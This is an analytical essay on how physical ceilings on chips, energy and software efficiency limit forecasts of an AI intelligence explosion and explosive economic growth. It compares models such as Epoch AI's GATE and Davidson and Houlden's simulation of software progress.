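Experts still disagree about how near the limit is. In 2023, Frank and Edwards estimated that transistors could improve by a factor of about 8 before thermal noise becomes a problem, while Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 200 for whole chips. The second estimate is higher largely because it also allows for shrinking wiring and circuit overheads.

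### Does falling research productivity mean a limit is near?

For a forecast in which AI does decades of research in a few years, progress per unit of research would be a better guide than progress per decade. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures this for several fields. It divides the growth rate of some output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers, which it estimates as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

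Research productivity fell in almost every area studied. Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by almost 7% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and halved about every 13 years for the American economy as a whole.

Researchers pick the easier ideas first, which is enough to explain a decline in research productivity at any distance from a physical limit. These declines therefore don't show on their own that limits are near. Chip research productivity was already falling in 1971, when the smallest features on a chip were 10 micrometres wide, or about 40,000 silicon atoms. Medical research shows a similar decline, although nobody knows of a physical limit on lifespan.

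Research productivity might still fall more per doubling when a technology is near its limit. Chip density doubled about every two years, and research productivity fell by about 13% per doubling. Crop yields took about 55 years to double, and research productivity fell roughly 15-fold in that time. Crops are within a factor of two or three of the limits on photosynthesis, while chips had many orders of magnitude to go, so we would expect this pattern if limits matter. But these are only two fields, and they differ in other ways. For instance, plant breeders have to wait for a crop to grow to see the result of an experiment.

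A better test would be to follow one technology and check whether each doubling takes a larger increase in research than the last. Chip density showed no clear sign of this up to 2014. A forecaster who has only a figure for falling research productivity should use it to estimate how hard progress is now, and use physics to estimate the distance to the limit.

### From a fundamental limit to a practical one

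These cases suggest some working rules.

1. Use the limit of the design that people are actually building. Treat a possible successor as a separate technology, with its own limit and its own, probably poor, starting point.
2. For a mature energy converter or bulk process, assume that the best plants end up 1.3 to 2.5 times short of that limit, which takes 0.1 to 0.4 OOMs off the headroom. Allow more where tiny flaws matter, as with the strength of materials.
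3. Ask what equipment each further saving needs. Where energy is cheap and machines are scarce, progress will stop further from the limit.
4. Make gains shrink as the gap closes, instead of running the old trend up to the limit and stopping it there.
5. Before treating a plateau as a limit, check whether anyone was still trying to improve that measure.
6. Put a wider error on the date than on the level.

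The second rule matters most where headroom is small, because subtracting 0.4 OOMs leaves almost nothing of a headroom of 0.5 OOMs but hardly changes one of 6. The rule fails if the starting point is a limit that no existing design approaches. For example, the central CMOS estimate is about 4 OOMs below the limit from erasing bits, so a discount of 0.4 OOMs would miss nearly all of that difference.

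Three technologies are very weak evidence about how progress slows near limits. All three were successes with long records, and a technology that engineers abandoned far from its limit would not have made the list, so these three probably used more of their headroom than is usual. The rates also depend on the choice of dates, especially for supercomputers after 2022, where the rate per decade is an extrapolation from four years of data. The gap for chips depends on an estimated limit that could easily be wrong by a factor of five. None of the three is software, which has no known limit to measure progress against.

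## Putting ceilings into intelligence-explosion models

Forethought combines the separate limits on software, chips and energy by adding up the orders of magnitude of effective compute that each allows. The total depends on which feedback loops are running.

| Loops running | Sum | Total (OOMs) | GPT-sized jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Software and chip technology | 12 + 6 | 18 | 6 |
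| All three, with energy captured on Earth | 12 + 6 + 5 | 23 | 8 |
| All three, with all the Sun's energy | 12 + 6 + 5 + 9 | 32 | 11 |

The last column uses a conversion by Davidson and colleagues, who count 3 OOMs of effective compute as one jump the size of that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### The 5 OOMs for chip production

Forethought based this figure on electricity. It estimated in March 2025 that data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1–0.3%. Forethought assumes this share could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%, while energy capture grows 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the electricity used by AI chips 300,000-fold, or by 5.5 OOMs, which Forethought rounds to 5.

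AI's share has probably grown a lot since then. Davidson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, and use this as a proxy for the number of chips. If AI's electricity use grew at the same rate until December 2026, its share would now be 0.3–1% and could rise only about 30-fold more. That lowers the term to 5.0 OOMs. Binder's estimate that panels on all land would supply 1,700 times current electricity use lowers it to 4.7. The proxy is rough because revenue also rises with prices, but an error of a factor of two either way would change the term by only 0.3.

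### Whether the terms can simply be added

Effective compute is energy per second times operations per joule times the value of each operation. The units are consistent, but the terms depend on each other in several ways.

More hardware may be of little use without more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, the optimal amount of training data grows with the square root of the computation, so a training run 11 OOMs larger would need about 300,000 times as much data. Part of the 12 OOMs for software also depends on more and better data, so a data shortage would limit the gains from both hardware and software.

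Chip technology and chip production also affect each other. Chips near Landauer's limit would probably have to run slowly, so an economy would need far more of them to use the same power. On the other hand, Davidson and colleagues expect new chip designs to allow software improvements suited to them, which would make the combined gain larger than the sum of the separate gains.

Forethought also counts from two different starting points, using a future AI trained with 10²⁹ FLOP for its 12 OOMs and 2025 for the hardware terms. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation and investment drive each other, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so reaching 10²⁹ would take a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 OOMs. Developers would get much of that increase from more and better chips, which would use up some of the hardware headroom. Counted from the arrival of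 that future AI, the total for Earth could therefore be as low as 20 OOMs instead of 23. Counted from 2025, it would be above 23, because the 12 OOMs leave out software progress made before that AI arrives.

These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the terms. Adding 6 to 16 OOMs for software, 2.4 to 6.7 for chips and 4.7 to 5.5 for production gives a total of 13 to 28 OOMs. Forecasters also rarely expect progress to reach these limits soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that, with a software feedback loop, effective training compute could grow about a trillionfold (12 OOMs) within a decade.

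### GATE: growth shrinks with the remaining headroom

Epoch AI writes the growth rate of hardware efficiency H as the rate that research would produce without any limit, multiplied by

Λ = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

Here H₀ is the starting value and H_max the maximum. Λ is the fraction of the original headroom that is left, measured in OOMs. If there were 5 OOMs of headroom at the start and engineers have gained one, progress runs at 80% of the rate it would have without a ceiling. Software efficiency follows the same rule with its own maximum.

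This ceiling slows progress from the start. At GATE's starting rate for hardware, 27.5% a year, covering half of a 5-OOM gap would take 21 years without the ceiling and 29 years with it. Each further halving of the gap takes another 29 years. Heat engines and aluminium smelters followed roughly this pattern, closing a fairly steady share of their remaining gap each decade.

Epoch AI justifies a ceiling with a table of fundamental limits adapted from Markov (2014). The table includes the diffraction limit on how fine a pattern light can print, Amdahl's law on the gain from parallel processors, Landauer's limit, the speed of light, Shannon's limit on communication, and Turing's proof that some problems have no algorithm. The model's default values come from separate estimates, not from these limits.

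| Quantity | Start | Default maximum | Range for the maximum | Default headroom (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency (FLOP a year per dollar) | 10¹⁸ | 10²³ | 10²¹–10²⁵ | 5 |
| Software efficiency | 1 | 10⁴ or 10⁵ | 50–10⁸ | 4 or 5 |
| Usable computing (FLOP a year) | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁸ | 9 × 10³⁴–5 × 10⁴¹ | 10.3 |

For hardware, Epoch AI multiplies the CMOS limit of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule by the energy a dollar would buy at one cent per kilowatt-hour, then spreads the result over ten years. The resulting headroom is about one order of magnitude too large, because the limit is for 4-bit operations and the starting value is for an H100 at 16 bits. The calculation also leaves out the price of the chip. Epoch AI acknowledges that other bottlenecks may stop progress before energy efficiency or energy prices reach their limits.

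The software maximum is 10⁴ in GATE's parameter table and 10⁵ in the accompanying text, which calls it "highly speculative". Epoch AI considered three arguments for setting it. A calculation of the least computation needed to learn to classify images suggests 10 OOMs of headroom, and a comparison with the human brain suggests 12. The default follows the third and most cautious argument, that software gained about 4 OOMs in the decade after 2014 and could plausibly gain another 4. This is evidence about the next decade or so, but little evidence of where improvement must stop.

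GATE limits usable computing to account for waste heat. Its default limit assumes that chips reach the CMOS efficiency limit and together use about 1.6 petawatts, 1% of the power the Earth radiates. If Q is the computing people have built and C_L is the limit, the usable amount is Q / (1 + Q / C_L). The loss is small until Q is close to C_L, and is only 9% when Q is a tenth of C_L. Forethought's assumptions would allow up to 3 × 10⁴² FLOP a year on Earth, 15,000 times GATE's default. Only a factor of two comes from assuming more energy, and nearly all the rest comes from using Landauer's limit instead of the CMOS limit.

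### Davidson and Houlden: returns fall to zero

Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling into the returns to research, r. Their simulation of software progress repeats two steps:

1. Multiply the time the last doubling took by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the time for the next one.
2. Subtract r₀ / N from r, where r₀ is its starting value and N the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling.

The exponent p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Its median is 0.3. While r is above 1, the exponent in step 1 is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last.

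Because r falls in equal steps, it reaches 1, and progress stops accelerating, after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the headroom has been used. At the median r₀ of 1.2, that is a sixth of the headroom, or 1.8 of 11 OOMs. At the top of the range, an r₀ of 3.6, it is 72%, or 7.9 OOMs. Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of research inputs for hardware has historically doubled computing per dollar about five times. An r₀ of 5 would keep progress accelerating through 80% of the headroom, but conventional chips have only about 2.4 OOMs left, so the acceleration would end within 2 OOMs.

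Converting OOMs into N depends on Davidson and Houlden's assumptions. They equate one OOM of effective compute with one year of AI progress at recent rates, and assume that software supplied half of that progress and doubled every three months. Software alone would therefore need two years, or eight doublings, to produce a year of progress, so a ceiling 11 OOMs away is 88 doublings away.

These doublings take less time than the usual doublings of training efficiency because they measure the value of software as an equivalent number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden start with a doubling time of six months for training efficiency, then halve it because a more capable researcher is worth more than a second copy of the old one.

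### When the height of the ceiling matters

The table shows the procedure's results for three ceilings. Each run starts with software progress eight times faster than in 2020–2024, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the effect of fully automating AI research. The entries are years of AI progress achieved in the first year.

| r at the start | Ceiling at 6 OOMs | Ceiling at 11 OOMs | Ceiling at 16 OOMs | No ceiling |
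|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | infinite after 11 months |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.7 | infinite after 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 15.9 | infinite after 2.7 months |

When r starts below 1, progress slows so quickly that it never comes near any of the ceilings. When r starts at 1.2, raising the ceiling ten-billionfold adds less than two years of progress. From about 2.4 upwards, software uses nearly all its headroom within the year, so the result depends almost entirely on the modeller's guess about the ceiling.

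The fastest simulation runs also need a minimum doubling time. With r at 3.6 and a ceiling at 11 OOMs, software would double every 19 minutes at its peak, which is far too fast for any training run. Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute might at best double about once a day. Since 11 OOMs is only 37 doublings, that minimum would add at most five or six weeks, so it would barely change the total for the year even though it would greatly reduce the peak speed.

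Varying one input at a time across Davidson and Houlden's range, with the others at their medians, shows which ones matter most.

| Input | Range | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.4–3.6 | 1.0–11.0 |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2–32 times | 1.1–6.7 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6–16 OOMs | 3.4–5.2 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15–0.6 | 4.3–4.5 |

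Headroom ranks third, so a forecaster interested in the typical outcome would learn more from better evidence on r. The ranking changes for extreme outcomes, which require both a high r and a distant ceiling.

How progress slows as it approaches the ceiling can matter more than the ceiling's height. Davidson and Houlden admit that their equal steps could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit because further gains need enormous experiments, or stay high until the last OOM. Ord suggests an equation that fits the second case, in which the rate of improvement is f − f² / K, where f is the rate without a limit and improvement stops when f reaches K. One OOM below the ceiling, the limit slows accelerating growth by less than a tenth.

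The next table compares the rules for the same case, with r at 1.2 and a ceiling at 11 OOMs.

| How progress approaches the ceiling | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| Full speed, then an abrupt stop | 11.0 |
| Ord's equation | almost 11 |
| GATE's rule, with r constant | 6.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden's falling r | 4.4 |

The spread from 4.4 to 11 is much wider than the spread from changing the ceiling between 6 and 16 OOMs. GATE's rule lets progress accelerate through about two thirds of the headroom, compared with a sixth under Davidson and Houlden's. A modeller who reports only the height of the ceiling therefore leaves out the more important assumption, which is how much of the headroom progress accelerates through before it slows.

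### Published results

Davidson and Houlden drew all four inputs at random many times. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. At least three years of progress happened within four months in about 40% of runs, and at least ten years did in about 10%. The ceiling rules out some outcomes, such as thirty years of progress in one year, which would take 30 OOMs of headroom unless a new kind of AI could improve without needing more effective compute.

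They also tried starting before full automation, with a gradual speed-up, a median r of 1.7 and a ceiling 9 to 19 OOMs away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed near 60%. Because r and the ceiling both changed, this doesn't isolate the effect of headroom. Davidson's rerun changed only the headroom, by raising the cap on software gains, and showed the same pattern.

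Davidson's earlier model, published in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, simulates software research, chip research and rising spending together. According to Epoch AI, it capped software progress by comparison with the brain. Davidson's median estimate for training human-level AI was 10³⁶ FLOP, and a person's learning takes about 10²⁴, which leaves 12 OOMs of possible improvement. The ceiling therefore depends on how much compute it takes to train human-level AI. If training took only 10²⁹ FLOP, the same method would leave 5 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by adding a separate allowance for learning more efficiently than people do.

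AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also levels off at a limit of intelligence, but the limit affects its results less. The model estimates how long AI takes to go from automating all coding to superintelligence, defined as exceeding the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project reports that the limits slow progress somewhat but "usually don't greatly affect the takeoff" to that point. That makes sense, since AI can reach a fixed milestone before a distant ceiling matters. Davidson and Houlden set no such milestone, so their results are more sensitive to the ceiling.

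The projects also disagree about how likely progress is to accelerate. AI Futures Project focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In its median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, compared with about 60% for Davidson and Houlden. But Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant, while the AI Futures Model lets it grow, so AI in that model can still reach superintelligence even when the software loop alone would slow down.

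### Whether computing power runs short first

Sceptics argue that the software loop would stall long before it reached any ceiling on software, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. As *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains, this objection depends on computing power and research labour being complements, so that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often describe this with

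R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the research input, L the labour and C the computing power for experiments, each starting at 1. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and R stays finite however much labour AI supplies. With C fixed, even infinite labour raises R only fourfold if ρ is −0.5, and 32-fold if ρ is −0.2. Davidson and Houlden effectively set ρ to zero, which removes the cap.

A cap on research input can slow software progress so much that the ceiling on software becomes irrelevant. Suppose R has reached its maximum and ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate implied by Davidson and Houlden's medians. Each doubling of software then takes 19% longer than the last. After 40 doublings, or about five years' worth of AI progress, a doubling takes a thousand times as long as at the start, so it would make no practical difference whether the ceiling were 11 or 16 OOMs away.

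The evidence on ρ is thin. AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their work by 40%, a fairly mild dependence. But Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with 900 times as much labour on the same hardware, and nobody has worked under similar conditions. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more pessimistic and doubt that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude.

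Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that fixed computing power and the months needed to train each new model would slow progress, but finds that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which is the condition for acceleration. Training time looks like the lesser obstacle. When Davidson and Houlden assumed that developers would spend part of each software gain on shortening training runs, the chance of three years of progress in one year changed by only about a percentage point.

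A high average r may not be enough for an explosion either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates separate returns for making AI cheaper to run and for making it more capable. In its model, an explosion requires both to be above 1, so high returns on efficiency can't make up for poor returns on capability. The model leaves out computing bottlenecks, however.

Hardware could also limit the use of existing software. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the computing power available with the amount needed when software first becomes good enough for human-level AI. Eight times the required amount would be more than enough, but with only three quarters of it, people would have to wait for more. At the paper's illustrative growth rate of 0.25 a year, closing that gap would take about 14 months if the requirement stayed the same.

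Some older arguments for an early limit are much weaker. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that all exponential growth ends, and expects limits on computing, algorithms and data to stop AI at roughly human level. But the fact that growth must end somewhere is no evidence that it will end near human level. A reader pointed out in the comments that human learning shows better algorithms exist.

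A computing bottleneck need not be permanent, because the chip loops can relieve it. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which a software explosion slows after about 3 OOMs, and progress accelerates again once AI improves chips and robots build more of them. The software loop would then resume with more computing power for experiments. In that scenario, the early pace depends on ρ, and the limits on chips and energy matter only after years of industrial growth.

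## Putting ceilings into economic growth models

Growth models describe the output of a whole economy, which needs energy and materials as well as AI. The simplest way to use headroom in such a model is to convert it into doublings. A resource that can grow H-fold and doubles every T years reaches its ceiling after

t = T × log₂ H

An energy ceiling of 330 to 3,000 times current use allows 8.4 to 11.6 doublings. Forethought adds a factor of a billion for energy captured in space, which allows another 30 doublings.

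| Growth of energy use | Time to grow 330-fold | Time to grow 3,000-fold | Time for a further billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 196 years | 271 years | 701 years |
| 15% a year | 41 years | 57 years | 148 years |
| 30% a year | 22 years | 31 years | 79 years |
| One doubling a year | 8.4 years | 11.6 years | 30 years |
| One doubling every 16 days | 4.4 months | 6.1 months | 16 months |

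Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. Electricity use would then reach any given ceiling in about a fifth of the time. Raising the ceiling tenfold would allow only 3.3 more doublings of electricity use.

The row for one doubling a year is too fast at the start, because the first two doublings take 6.6 years in one of Binder's scenarios for the transition. With that slower start, the economy needs 13 to 16 years to reach the ceiling instead of 8 to 12. The last row uses Binder's bound for a solar power system with storage and a long power line. That bound limits how fast growth can be with panels on the ground, so applying it to space is a purely arithmetic exercise.

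An economy that used all of the Sun's output would have to spread to other stars to keep growing, and the speed of light would then limit its growth rate. The volume it could reach after t years is proportional to t³, so the volume grows at a rate of 3/t. That rate is 3% a year after a century of expansion and 0.3% after a thousand years.

### Growth with a fixed factor

Economists often represent a natural limit as a fixed factor, an input that nobody can make more of. In GATE, Epoch AI writes output as

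Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

Here T is the work done by people and AI, K is physical capital, and F is a fixed factor such as land or natural resources. A is general productivity, which the model holds constant. Once AI can do every task, the economy can expand both T and K, and F is the only fixed input.

Whether F then stops growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. To see this, combine T and K into a single input X, set A to 1, and write

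Y = [(1−μ) X^ρ + μ F^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As with labour and computing power in AI research, a lower ρ means the inputs are harder to substitute. If X and F both start at 1, μ is the share of income that initially goes to the owners of the fixed factor.

Suppose μ is 0.1, and the economy reinvests enough that X would double every year if nothing held it back, so dX/dt = 0.69Y. When ρ is 0, the function takes GATE's form, and the solution is

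Y = (1 + 0.069t)^9

When ρ is −1, the solution is

Y = X / (0.9 + 0.1X), where 0.9 ln X + 0.1(X − 1) = 0.69t

The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years | No fixed factor | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 15 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 114 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 1 million | 2,500 | 9.2 |
| Eventual limit | none | none | 10 |

The two economies with a fixed factor start with the same growth rate and income shares, so a modeller could not tell from today's national accounts which one to expect. Output grows by more than 30% a year for 20 years when ρ is 0, but for only three years when ρ is −1. In the latter case, the owners of the fixed factor receive 81% of all income by the tenth year. Trammell and Korinek accordingly list the importance of natural resources among the things that determine whether wages rise or fall after full automation.

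Energy has 8 to 12 doublings left, so treating it as fixed from the start would be too strict. It is better to let F grow along with X until F reaches its ceiling, then hold it there. With ρ at −1, this raises the limit on output from 10 times today's level to between 3,300 and 30,000 times. Headroom determines when the fixed factor starts to slow growth, while the growth still possible after that depends on ρ.

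Better technology can also offset a fixed factor. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that raising productivity by 1% takes about 3.1% more research. If research grows in step with output, then 1% more output eventually raises productivity by about 0.32% (1/3.1). If ρ is 0, growth therefore accelerates as long as the inputs that people can expand have a combined exponent above 0.68, a threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023. A fixed factor with an exponent of 0.1 leaves 0.9 for those inputs, well above the threshold. But if ρ is negative, the fixed factor becomes more important as it gets scarcer, and the economy eventually falls below the threshold.

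### Tasks that machines can't do

The same mathematics describes an economy in which people must still do some of the work. GATE combines tasks with a negative ρ, so tasks that AI can't do limit output much as scarce land would. Software, for example, is about 2% of American GDP, and with ρ at −1, an infinite supply of it would make the economy only 2% richer.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how far output could rise if AI did an unlimited amount of some tasks and displaced workers moved into the rest. If 10% of tasks were left to workers and ρ were −0.4, output could grow about 3,200-fold. That is 11.6 doublings, about the same as the highest energy ceiling in the table. If 25% were left to workers and ρ were −2, a case they consider pessimistic, output could grow only eightfold. That is three doublings, so in that case growth would stop long before the economy ran short of energy.

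*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies a formal definition of a bottleneck to physical work. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of doing slightly more of it. People might keep doing such a task because no amount of computing can automate it, or because automating it takes more computing than the economy will ever have.

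The second reason is unlikely to matter for long because the ceiling on computing is so high. GATE's default limit on usable computing is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, that could run almost 800,000 digital workers for every person alive. Computing would run short at that level only if a task were extraordinarily hard to automate, although it might well run short before computing reaches the limit.

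Models can also cap productivity directly. GATE does this for hardware and software but leaves out all other technological progress, which MacAskill and Moorhouse include. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-millionfold in a decade and general productivity rises about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at recent rates.

A 50-fold gain is only 1.7 OOMs, but some industries could not achieve it on a physical measure. Aluminium smelters, for instance, could not make 50 times as much metal from the same electricity, because today's smelters are already within a factor of three of the limit. Most of the gain would have to come from using less labour, equipment and material, or from making different products. General productivity has no physical maximum that a modeller can look up, so a model with several industries should give each its own ceiling.

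### Extrapolating a learning curve without a floor

The learning curve that Davidson and Hadshar use in *The industrial explosion* has a ceiling on the number of robots, 9 OOMs above the starting number, but no floor on the doubling time. It can be written as

T = T₀ N^(−1/b)

Here T is the doubling time once the number of robots has grown N-fold, T₀ is the initial doubling time of one year, and b is how many times the robot population must double for the doubling time to halve. Davidson and Hadshar use values of b from 1 to 5. Without the ceiling, growth would be hyperbolic, with infinitely many robots after b / ln 2 years. The table compares their extrapolation with one in which the doubling time can't fall below 16 days. It also includes a slower case, because the learning rates they collected for energy, chemicals and farming go up to 10.

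| b | Final doubling time without a floor | Growth before it falls to 16 days (OOMs) | Years to reach 10¹⁴ robots without a floor | Years with a 16-day floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 hours | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 6 days | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 46 days | does not reach it | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The two fastest cases are impossible if robots depend on a power system like Binder's, because power could not expand quickly enough. The conflict is milder when b is 5, since six days is not far below the nine days of Binder's fastest design, and very small machines might be even faster.

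The energy needed to make robots also limits how fast their number can double. Suppose a robot contains 50 kilograms of iron, which takes at least 330 megajoules to extract from ore. At the 100 watts that Davidson and Hadshar allow each robot, that takes 38 days, even if the robot itself uses none of the energy. For human-sized robots to double in hours, each would need far more power, so the Earth could support far fewer of them.

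A learning curve misses these limits because it describes how cost fell over a past range of production. Much of the early fall comes from better designs, less waste and larger factories, which can shrink some costs almost to nothing. But the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of iron stays the same, so energy makes up a growing share of the remaining cost. Davidson and Hadshar warn that some other type of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold robots back. Energy systems, which they left out of the calculation, appear to be one such type.

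A simple correction is to add the floor T_min to the curve:

T = T_min + (T₀ − T_min) N^(−1/b)

When b is 3, the abrupt floor in the table delays the last robot by only about six months but makes the final doubling time more than 40 times longer. Forecasters can almost ignore the floor if they only want to know when robots will be abundant, but not if they want to know whether a country could overtake its rivals within a week.

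GATE makes fast growth expensive instead of ruling it out. Expanding the capital stock at a rate g costs 1 + ag/2 times the price of the new capital, where a is roughly the time over which capital can double without serious strain. If a is one year, doubling every year adds about 35% to the cost, and doubling every 16 days raises the cost to almost nine times the price of the capital. This slows growth smoothly, but the modeller still needs evidence to choose a, and past economies never grew fast enough to provide much.

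### Whether limits rule out explosive growth

Economists in this debate usually call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. Energy supply could grow at that rate for 22 to 31 years before reaching its ceiling on Earth. So even if every dollar of output needed as much energy as it does now, the ceiling wouldn't stop explosive growth until then.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same conclusion and also consider land. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves nearly 2 OOMs of room. They argue that 100-fold growth would still be explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. The 20-year limit is slightly generous, since 100-fold growth at 30% a year takes less than 18 years. Their figures for sunlight are inconsistent, with one implying 3 OOMs of room and another implying 4, but 3 is enough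 for their argument.

They are less confident about bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth rates have risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since farming began, and one major bottleneck appeared during that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. From this they derive a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up by a further order of magnitude. A single past case is very weak evidence, and they put the actual chance substantially lower. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work.

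Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving treats physical limits as the point where growth models stop applying, but holds that the models can still be useful before then. He takes other bottlenecks more seriously, including slow experiments, regulation and the time people need to adapt. His main reply is that the incentive to remove these bottlenecks would be huge, and that only one country would need to do so. He also notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year for four decades. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% annual growth below 50%, but says he spent very little time on the question.

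Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) uses physical limits to argue that today's growth is anomalous. At 2% a year, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, collapse, or speed up until it reaches its limits. The economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

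Those figures are generous, because an economy that doubled every year for 250 years could reach only a small part of the galaxy in that time. The argument against permanent growth is sound, but it doesn't make an explosion much more likely, since growth that has to stop within 8,200 years could just as well fade slowly. Karnofsky's case for an explosion relies on the long-run acceleration of the world economy, and the failed population forecast of 1960 shows that extrapolating such a trend can go badly wrong.

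Economists who expect slow growth mostly don't base their forecasts on physical limits. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. At a 3-point difference, machines' productivity at a task relative to workers' rises by one order of magnitude (OOM) in 78 years. If that pace continued, a physical limit several OOMs away would make no difference this century.

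The forecasts in this debate depend heavily on how fast machines improve and take over tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes Jones and Tonetti's estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by then, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. Even if energy use grew 13% a year, it would take 47 years to reach the lower of the two energy ceilings.

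At the other extreme, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research sectors that improve one another and an economy that pays for more research as it grows. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough.

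The growth theory behind the faster forecasts is also disputed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. This is implausible for AI, which could supply far more researchers than there are useful projects for them. The essay still treats a technological explosion as probable. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises the theory used by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, but also predicts that AI will greatly increase the pace of change.

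On this evidence, physical limits are a poor reason to dismiss explosive growth. The better objections are that automation may spread slowly and that the output of a few tasks may stay scarce. Either could slow growth before physical limits matter.

### Whether value can grow without more energy

An economy could keep growing after its energy use levelled off if it produced more value from each joule. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* argues that this can't go on indefinitely, because efficiency can't increase without limit. That is clearly true for a fixed service such as heating water, but less obvious when people can switch to services that need less energy.

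The production function above shows what such a switch requires. If ρ stays negative, output stops growing at a fixed multiple of the energy supply unless technology keeps raising the value of each joule. If ρ is positive, other inputs can replace energy completely, and energy's share of income falls towards zero. One rich person could then buy the world's entire energy supply with a tiny fraction of their income, even though everyone else would still need food and heat. A positive ρ might describe some industries for a while, but it is hard to believe for a whole economy over many OOMs.

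How long growth could continue depends on how far value per joule can rise. Each order of magnitude supports 116 years of 2% growth, but only 3.3 years of annual doubling. Better chips could raise value per joule by several orders of magnitude in an economy whose main product was computation, perhaps including digital minds. Software might raise it further, although nobody knows how much people would value the results.

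Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, considers how valuable life would have to become for the economy to keep growing at 2% a year. He imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Growth of 2% a year would pass that total within about 9,150 years. He accepts that this isn't a proof, since people might someday value an experience that much. But he thinks a civilisation that understood what it valued well enough to create such experiences would probably approach the limit quickly, instead of improving by 2% a year for millennia.

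His calculation shows how little of this growth could come from energy alone. Growing at 2% a year for 8,200 years would increase output by 70.5 OOMs. Capturing all of the Sun's output would provide about 13 of them, and capturing that of a hundred billion similar stars would provide another 11. The remaining 46 would have to come from producing more value per joule.

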